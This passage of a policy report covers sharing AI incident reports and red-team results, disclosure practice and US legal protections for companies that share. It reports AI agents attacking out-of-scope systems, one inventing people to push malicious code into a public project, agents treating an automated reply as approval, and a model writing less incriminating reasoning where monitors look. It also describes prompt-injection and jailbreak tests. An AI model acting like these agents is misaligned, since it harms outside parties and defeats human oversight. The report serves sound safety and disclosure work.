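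Anonymity also makes repairs harder to check. An outside tester has to run the repaired agent to see whether it fails again, which is impossible without knowing whose agent it is. Readers of an anonymous report therefore have to take the developer's word that the problem is fixed.

Ten reports without names about agents ignoring a spending limit might all concern one company's product, so an intermediary for AI incident reports would need to match reports before deleting the names, as NASA does.

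Aviation does not promise anonymity for accidents or crimes, and AI could draw a similar line. If an agent has broken into another organisation's system, the victim and the investigators need to know whose agent it was. De-identified reports suit near-misses better. When a browser blocks the accounting firm's agent before it submits the form, for example, there is no victim who needs the firm's name. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses, although established high-risk industries track them routinely.

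## Sharing the results of adversarial testing

Adversarial test results are hard to share anonymously, because other companies can't use a result without knowing what kind of system the testers attacked and under what conditions. Britain's government evaluators publish many of their results with the model's name. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help.

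### The Zero Energy test

AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model had to gain administrator control of the research systems, and AISI planted no weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem cut short another run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

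AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intrusion. AISI had also disabled one Windows protection because it didn't work well on the test machines, and a set-up error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. But AISI noted that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

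A company with a security team on duty therefore can't conclude that it would lose every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. On the day defenders received the results, he also advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

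The testing company Irregular seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the two evaluators built different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning, but someone who saw only the headlines could not reconcile them.

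### What a result consists of

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an invoice, and a wholesaler's payment agent changes a supplier's bank details in 5% of attempts. Another company needs five more facts before it can use that figure.

| Part of the result | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and tools | Model version, harness, access to the mailbox and the accounting system | Without access to the accounting system, the same model could do no damage there |
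| Attack class | Instructions hidden in a document the agent reads | Determines which defences might help |
| Attempts | 20 per task, each from a fresh start | More attempts give an attack more chances to work |
| Success criterion | The accounting system saved a changed account number | A looser criterion might count a change that the agent only proposed |
| Safeguards | Content filter on, human approval off | A deployer that requires approval faces a lower risk |

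Safeguards can affect an agent's test results as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI gave both models written rules on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%, which narrowed the gap from more than fivefold to less than threefold. Users get these rules by default, so the second pair of figures is the better guide for most deployers.

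The success criterion needs just as much care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-known set of "harmful" requests that researchers used to test whether models would break their developers' rules. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A developer can learn very little about safety from a high success rate on such requests.

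### Why a bare percentage can't be compared

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% chance per attempt, a criminal who sends the wholesaler 20 doctored invoices has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once. A tester could honestly report the success rate as either 5% per attempt or 64% over 20 attempts.

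A test with no successes also doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that 60 attempts in a row all fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a tester who sees no success in 60 attempts can't rule out a rate near 5%. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

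The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted per query, in OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions. It also reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. Repetition explains only part of the difference, because at a 0.21% success rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is about 3%. Gray Swan also used 1,810 attacks picked from its own competitions, and these attacks were probably stronger than OpenAI's average attack.

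Researchers make this mistake in published comparisons too. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. A request that succeeds just 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the study mostly showed the effect of making more attempts.

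Errors in scoring can also create a difference where none exists. Testers usually let a program judge whether each attack succeeded, and the average rate it reports is

*measured rate = (share of real successes it counts × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate)).*

In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the results correctly for both. Yet the judge's results give a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This can happen if the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. The paper cites a real case in which judges often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models.

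Test results also depend on the age of the attacks. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses prompts designed to defeat the company's earlier models, so OpenAI expects those models to do worse than a new one. The test is a fair way to check whether old attacks still work, but it exaggerates how much safer the new model is against attacks designed for it.

These problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. Companies should therefore share the outcome of every attempt and the scoring rule, so that recipients can calculate the rate they need.

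### Two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders

In September 2026, OpenAI and AISI each published tests comparing how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol stay within the limits of a task. OpenAI found that Astra does this better than Sol, while AISI found that Astra exceeds the limits more often.

OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed a decoy prize outside the assigned target, where an agent could reach it by cheating. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. AISI ran its test in a simulation that included software projects outside the scope of the exercise. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite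 being told not to* (2026).

Both evaluators ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so safeguards probably don't explain the disagreement. Differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation, because an agent may take one kind of shortcut and leave another alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covered only two planted services, and that seeing no attacks there does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

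OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the reviewers couldn't see some of its misbehaviour.

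AISI's figure has weaknesses too. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. It also often asked for permission before attacking, and sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other systems. This later result is more useful to other developers because vague instructions don't explain it.

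Both tests grew out of earlier incidents. OpenAI designed the decoy exercise after the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI concluded that information from previous incidents is valuable for assessing models. A developer that receives a good incident report can use it to design tests for its own agents. AISI warned, however, that such tests may miss kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### A government test on the live internet

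AISI became interested in attacks on outside software partly because its own tests caused an incident in July 2026, which it described publicly in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

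AISI named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Counting runs gives a fairer comparison than counting actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%).

Even these rates are uncertain, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply when one attempt helps the next. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went outside that scope even when they had everything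 they needed.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and OpenAI published its own account the next day. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the targeted project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The process took a week, compared with the 83 days that Services Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach.

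The report is also useful to other evaluators because AISI explained its own errors. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. In October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

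### Earlier exchanges of test results

Evaluators have shared results across organisations in different ways for several years. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Outsiders can test an open model like this without its developer's permission.

In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it later found that a skilled attacker could combine them with hidden instructions to the agent and take control of the user's session about 50% of the time. Software specialists might have dismissed the flaws without help from AI specialists, who might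 never have found them on their own.

The same American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published an influential test of agent hijacking in January 2025. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a public set of tasks called AgentDojo. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The agent was the same throughout, so a customer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

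Later in 2025, Gray Swan ran a large public competition with the British and American institutes. Participants sent about 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Nearly all the agents still broke their rules on most of the tasks within 10 to 100 attempts. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, which is the strongest reason for developers to share them with one another.

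AISI also took part in an international exercise in July 2025, in which government institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise's main purpose was to improve the testing methods. Exercises like this help institutes agree on what counts as a success, which they must do before anyone can compare their figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. One test used factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of them, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Which behavior is better depends on the task, so the companies could not have ranked the models with a single score.

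### Who sees the results of government tests

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs in 2026 to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements cover models before and after release. Developers see results that could help them improve their products, and evaluators from other agencies may see them too. When the testing is classified, the public won't see the results, and many of the developer's engineers may not either.

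Publication rights are much less clear. CAISI's announcement said the agreements support information sharing but did not explain who may publish a finding or whether a developer can block publication. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. It had stopped publishing by November, so for now a deployer that wants a government's view of a new American model will learn more from the British institute.

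AISI's arrangements are voluntary too. As a trusted tester, it can turn off a developer's cyber filters, and it then publishes even unflattering findings on named models. It leaves names out of some publications. In July 2026, for instance, it summarised early lessons from attacks on the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. General lessons can help every company that uses such monitors without showing attackers in detail how to get past a particular company's monitor.

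AISI could find it harder to get access to new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. AISI still published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so its testing has continued in some form. But if AISI received models later, it would have less time to find flaws before customers started using them.

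The July incidents also raised questions about the contracts between developers and outside testers. After AISI and Irregular each reported one, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, approves internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. It also wanted clearer rules for notification. A good agreement would also set the terms of publication. The developer could get a fixed period to correct errors and repair the flaw, after which the tester could publish its findings and mark anything it had removed.

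### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

METR and Redwood's short investigation at OpenAI began with transcripts that the company had selected. Evaluators who worked there permanently could choose their own samples, learn how the company's systems fit together and notice when a test changes. They could also look at an agent's behaviour before an incident instead of arriving weeks after it.

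Evaluators who work inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, because they depend on it for access and share an office with its staff. The pledges will be most useful if evaluators can search records themselves, report a dangerous finding to the government or a victim without the company's approval, and publish on terms that the company can't change later. Someone other than the company should also decide whether the evaluators keep their jobs.

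The October guidance from CISA, the NSA and CAISSI encourages companies to work with "independent, external auditors", according to Johnson. It also tells them to test their controls with both human and AI attackers before relying on those controls, and to use AI attackers only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. An embedded evaluator could check that the company follows this last rule, which AISI's experience suggests is easy to get wrong.

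### Telling the developer first

In coordinated disclosure, the vendor learns about a software flaw before the public does. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. The main complication is that a weakness in a model is rarely limited to one vendor.

If a flaw affects several developers' systems, a researcher who reports it to only one of them leaves the others' customers exposed, even if that developer fixes it quickly. In Stanford CRFM's 2025 paper on flaw reporting, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a central organisation that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

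For the email flaw, in which a hidden sentence makes an office agent forward private files, staged disclosure could work like this:

1. **On the first day**, the hospital tells the agent's developer. It sends the exact sentence, the agent's settings, and the number of attempts and successes.
2. **Within a day or two**, the developer gives customers a temporary protection, such as requiring approval before the agent sends a file outside the organisation. They don't need the sentence itself.
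3. **Within about a week**, a coordinator sends other developers of email agents a confidential test to run on their own products.
4. **After the repairs, or on a fixed date**, the public learns about the kind of attack, the products affected and how well the repairs work.

In conventional disclosure, everyone but the vendor often has to wait for a patch. With AI agents, customers can act sooner because they control what the agent is allowed to do. A fixed disclosure date matters because a developer might otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely by claiming to be still working on a repair. Extensions should be allowed, since retraining a model can take longer than changing a few lines of code.

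The third step is the most delicate because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and competitors may use the information to criticise the first developer's product. But competitors can run the test without knowing the name of the developer or the hospital.

A single test sometimes produces two results that concern different people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model found multiple vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system. Flaws like these belong in ordinary vulnerability disclosure, for example through VINCE, because the software's maintainers have to fix them. A model's ability to find and combine such flaws is a separate result that concerns AI developers and governments.

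### What "fixed" means for a model

Retraining a model to resist an attack usually only makes the attack less likely to succeed, and a slightly different version of it may still work. A software patch, by contrast, can often remove a flaw completely. If a program accepts a password it should reject, an engineer can correct the check and prove that the old attack no longer works.

OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its new models. This regression testing catches old weaknesses that return, but a model could pass by learning to recognise the old prompts. OpenAI therefore takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it did not use to produce the training data. It also runs longer tests in which attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

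Another measure of progress is how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025. Testers could still get past the protections of every system they examined, and a delay of a few hours is unlikely to stop a determined criminal, though it would stop a casual user.

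A developer should therefore describe a repair with numbers and conditions, not just call the flaw "fixed". For the wholesaler's agent, the developer might report no successes in 600 new attempts with the normal safeguards on. That would support a claim that the attack's success rate is below about 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, a criminal who sent 200 doctored invoices could expect one to work, so the wholesaler should also keep a person in charge of changes to bank details. If the software itself blocks unapproved changes to bank details, the developer can call that part of the problem fixed with much more confidence.

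The developer also needs to run the test again after each change to the model, its tools or the harness.

### How much to publish

A full report of a successful attack contains the instructions for repeating it. Criminals may do so in minutes, while a developer needs days or weeks to retrain a model and some customers never change their settings. The danger is greatest with open-weight models. Their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack may work for as long as anybody uses those copies.

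Keeping test results secret also has drawbacks. Other developers keep selling agents with the same flaw, and their customers keep giving those agents access to email and money. Attackers may find the flaw on their own, and then secrecy hinders only the defenders. Independent researchers also can't check a developer's claim that a repair works unless they know what it was supposed to stop.

Even a test result that doesn't explain how to carry out an attack can help an attacker a little. AISI's figures show which models can break into a network and that a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically costs $168. A criminal could use them to decide which model's safeguards are worth attacking. Publishing the figures still seems justified, because defenders need them to judge how urgently to improve their networks, and a criminal would still have to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off.

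For most model flaws, the best compromise is to give the working attack to developers who can test it safely, and to publish the attack class, the conditions and the success rates. Deployers should get advice on protections as soon as it exists. The full attack should stay confidential longer if it works on many models and needs little skill, or if no fix is available. The coordinator should release more detail if criminals are already using the attack, because secrecy then mostly benefits the criminals.

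## Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports an agent's failure can face two legal risks. A customer might sue over the report itself, for example because it revealed private data, and a victim or regulator might use the report as evidence in a case about the failure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies well against the first risk but much less against the second, and it is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

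### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", the two kinds of data in CISA's automated feed. The Act's definitions cover more than the feed usually carries. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the things the Act lists, including security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, and other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. For the email flaw, the hidden sentence is an indicator, and a filter that removes it is a defensive measure.

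A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information. Merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service doesn't count. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, so it could cover an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is there that isn't directly related to the threat. Suppose the wholesaler's vendor wants to share the transcript of the agent that used a bookkeeper's password. The vendor could keep her account name, because the agent used the account, but would have to delete the suppliers' bank details. A company that skips this step may lose its protection, because the Act covers only sharing that follows its rules.

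*President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists most of the protections below. The limits come from the text of the Act.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over the sharing itself | Victims can still sue over the incident |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures | They may not exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition |
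| Public records | Federal, state and local bodies must withhold the information from people who request it | Other parts of the same report may not qualify |
| Privilege and trade secrets | A company that shares with the government keeps both protections | An ordinary business document does not become privileged |
| Regulation | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | A regulator may argue that the activity was unlawful |

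Perkins Coie also writes that the Act limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity purposes. But one of the Act's exceptions lets agencies use it to investigate and prosecute computer fraud. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack under the Act, prosecutors could in principle have used the indicators against OpenAI.

According to CNA, companies are also protected when they monitor their own systems for threats, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. A developer might rely on this protection when it searches agent transcripts that contain customers' emails, as long as it is looking for security threats.

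### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the Act lapsed until 12 November, when a funding bill restored it through 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed a renewal through 30 September that applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September a stopgap funding law extended the Act to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

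The first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But it lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to cover the gap later, as it did. A longer lapse might reduce sharing more, especially in new programmes. In a July letter to House leaders, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations said that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections, a view they attributed to the administration.

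Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The definition would not help a company whose agent had filled in the wrong form unless Congress also added such failures to the list of indicators.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal of the Act because he wants it to address free-speech concerns. The defence bill also has problems, including a dispute over money for the war with Iran. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that might combine the defence bill with government funding, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). The Ritz Herald's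 *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing funding the government into late March. If Congress agrees only on that funding and again attaches the Act to it, companies will face the same uncertainty in the spring.

### Applying the definitions to three reports

The definitions fit some reports about agents much better than others. This table applies them to reports of a prompt-injection method, an agent that entered another company's system, and an agent that sent a false tip to the police. The classifications follow the Act's wording, and a court might disagree with them.

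| Report | Seems covered | Arguable | Seems outside the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The hidden sentence, the weakness it exploits and the setting that blocks it | Success rates against other models | The developer's launch plans |
| Break-in by an agent | The stolen password, the exploited flaw, server addresses and a description of the data taken | The prompt and the agent's reasoning | Why managers allowed the test to continue |
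| False police tip | Any security control that the agent defeated to reach the internet | The tip, as harm to the integrity of police records | Why the agent invented a crime |

The first report is the easiest to fit under the Act because prompt injection gets an agent to do what a security control should prevent. It is less clear whether the Act covers a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot produce forbidden text. The jailbreak defeats one of the developer's safety rules, but under the Act a "security control" protects information systems. A test showing that a model will give dangerous advice on biology may therefore fall outside the Act, even though other developers would very much want to see it.

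The Act protects only part of a report on a break-in by an agent. The password the agent used, which the victim needs to know, is plainly an indicator. Another developer wants to know why the agent looked for a password. The company could argue that the agent's reasoning is an "attribute" of the threat, which the Act's list includes. That argument gets weaker the more the report covers decisions by the company's staff rather than the agent's actions.

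Information about the false tip has the weakest claim to protection. Anthropic's model used a public service, and the police department's computers worked as they should. A lawyer could argue that an invented homicide damages the integrity of police information, but by that reading almost every lie on a website would be a cybersecurity threat. If the model had got around a network block to reach the internet, a description of that step would qualify for protection.

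Lawyers are cautious even about software flaws, which fit the Act better than most agent failures do. The law firm Wiley, in an alert on Mondaq, recommends that a company see a lawyer if it is unsure whether the Act fully covers its work with Gold Eagle. If the Act doesn't, the company may be able to get similar protection from the terms of its participation. Goodwin, another law firm, warned in April that companies face uncertainty about information sharing and liability under the White House's AI and cyber policies (Goodwin, 2026).

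### Where a company sends the report

When a company shares an indicator with the federal government, its protection from lawsuits depends on where it sends the report. Under the Act, companies normally submit indicators by email, web form or automated feed through a Department of Homeland Security process that CISA runs. A company can also discuss with another federal agency an indicator it has already shared, or talk to its own regulator about a threat.

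An indicator sent only to CAISI or the NSA, neither of which belongs to Homeland Security, would probably keep its exemption from public-records requests, its privilege and its protection from regulatory use. The Homeland Security and Justice departments read the Act this way in their guidance for companies. But the guidance doesn't extend the protection from lawsuits to such a report, so a customer who objected to it could sue the company.

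A company can reduce this risk by first filing the indicators with CISA, then explaining the case to CAISI as a follow-up to information it has already shared. This seems to fit the exception, although the exception covers only discussion of the threat and ways to defend against it.

The order can't help with content that the Act doesn't cover, which is the content CAISSI most needs. Explanations of why an agent acted are the least likely to qualify as indicators under the Act. The October Key Practices call for these explanations but, as National Law Review points out, are expressly not legal guidance.

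Companies don't need to go through the federal channel to share information with one another. The Act would protect OpenAI if it gave Hugging Face the stolen credentials it found. But the Act's definition of a permitted recipient excludes foreign governments, so OpenAI might have had no special protection under American law for its warning to Services Australia.

### Other ways to keep a report confidential

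The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets companies submit sensitive information about essential services to the government. CISA runs the programme, known as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). The company must submit the information voluntarily and include a statement asking for protection. If CISA accepts it, the government must keep it out of public records. If the company acted in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent.

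Unlike the 2015 Act, this restricts the use of the report as evidence in a lawsuit about the incident. It might also suit the false police tip better. The 2002 law covers information about interference with critical infrastructure, including misuse of communication systems that breaks the law or threatens public safety. Emergency services count as critical infrastructure, so a developer could argue that a false homicide report qualifies. The argument wouldn't work for the accounting firm, since a state revenue department's registration form is much less likely to count as critical infrastructure.

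PCII protection covers only the information a company submits. A victim can still ask a court for the company's original logs, and prosecutors can use the submission itself in a criminal case. A report sent only to CAISI wouldn't get this protection, because the company has to submit it through CISA's programme.

For other federal reports, a company can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality from CAISI before sending a transcript, and mark the confidential passages, because the agency may have to release the rest.

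The NSA can refuse more public records requests than CAISI can, because a 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities and it can classify some reports. This protects a developer's information from competitors but not from other parts of the government.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make an agent's logs privileged by emailing them to a lawyer. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security company's report on the breach. A law firm had formally commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

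An after-action report on an agent could fail the same test, especially once official guidance makes such reports routine. National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. It would probably be safest for engineers to write a factual account that the company expects to share, and for lawyers to write a separate analysis of the company's legal position. Even then, a company that voluntarily gives the legal analysis to an agency risks losing the privilege against everyone else, because most federal appeals courts don't accept a waiver that applies only to the government. The 2015 Act removes that risk only for indicators and defensive measures.

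### Who could use a report against the company

The details that make a report useful to other developers can also help people sue the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a candid account shows when a company discovered a failure, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. For example, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the earlier alerts and the decision to continue the tests. Other developers can learn from those passages how warnings get lost, but a victim's lawyer could quote them to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger.

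It is still unclear which law would apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. A developer can argue that it never intended the access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use that law, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or new legislation, and finds that existing law may not provide a clear answer. Evidence of what the developer intended or knew could decide such a case, so the uncertainty makes it riskier for a company to report an incident frankly.

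In October, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). A court would still need a law that makes the company responsible.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may be the first to test the question. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that on 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

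If a developer had advertised its agents as safely contained, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the company's incident reports. The 2015 Act would not necessarily prevent this, because it protects "lawful activities" from regulation and the FTC would be claiming that the advertisement was unlawful. The FTC can also demand the company's original records, which the Act doesn't protect. Still, a developer that sent CISA only the technical indicators would have a better argument for protection than one that sent a long account admitting its failures.

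Investors may also sue if a listed company describes its controls as effective while knowing about a serious escape. The dates in an incident report would help show what the company knew when it made the statement. This has become more important since Anthropic went public, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions.

The 2015 Act leaves contracts in force, so a vendor that promised a customer confidentiality can still be in breach if it shares the customer's data. Older contracts may forbid even the disclosures to affected parties that the October practices recommend. National Law Review recommends reviewing clauses on notification, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (who pays for a loss). A short clause allowing the vendor to share de-identified incident details would help, as long as the customer agrees to it before an incident occurs.

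### The task force's call for leniency

In November the task force urged federal agencies to be more lenient with some companies after AI-related cyber incidents. The available accounts differ on which companies would benefit.

| Account | Who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Reuters, citing the administration's statement | Infrastructure operators that disclose vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Geller, quoting the task force | Companies whose defences AI-driven attacks overwhelmed |
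| Bloomberg, citing an unnamed official | AI companies that report serious security incidents |

A White House task force recommended that regulators not take enforcement action against the victims of AI-driven attacks (Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*). It reasoned that the risks had changed, so defences that had been reasonable a short time ago might no longer be enough. A Reuters report published by CNA covers the task force's meeting on 12 November.

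The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relays Bloomberg's report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, saying that officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, because existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. The newspaper presents this as a change from the task force's threats in October.

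The accounts differ greatly. If the leniency covers only victims, it helps Hugging Face but not OpenAI. Reuters and Geller draw on the administration's own words, so their narrower version is more reliable on this point than a translated anonymous summary. The November statement therefore may not protect a developer whose agent has broken into another company.

It isn't binding and can't stop a lawsuit, and state attorneys general could still act. Federal regulators may choose to follow it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, which makes leniency more plausible, but the FTC had already begun investigating developers.

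A 12-month limit would also leave companies unsure whether the promise covered a reported incident permanently or only until the period ended. Regulators can take years to finish a case, so if coverage ended with the period, a company that reported in month 11 could lose its protection while the case was still open.

### The case for a safe harbour, and against it

A safe harbour limits the legal consequences of a disclosure made under set conditions. Supporters argue that companies won't describe their own mistakes honestly if doing so could ruin them. McGregor also thinks fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent, and pilots' willingness to report in exchange for limited immunity supports the argument.

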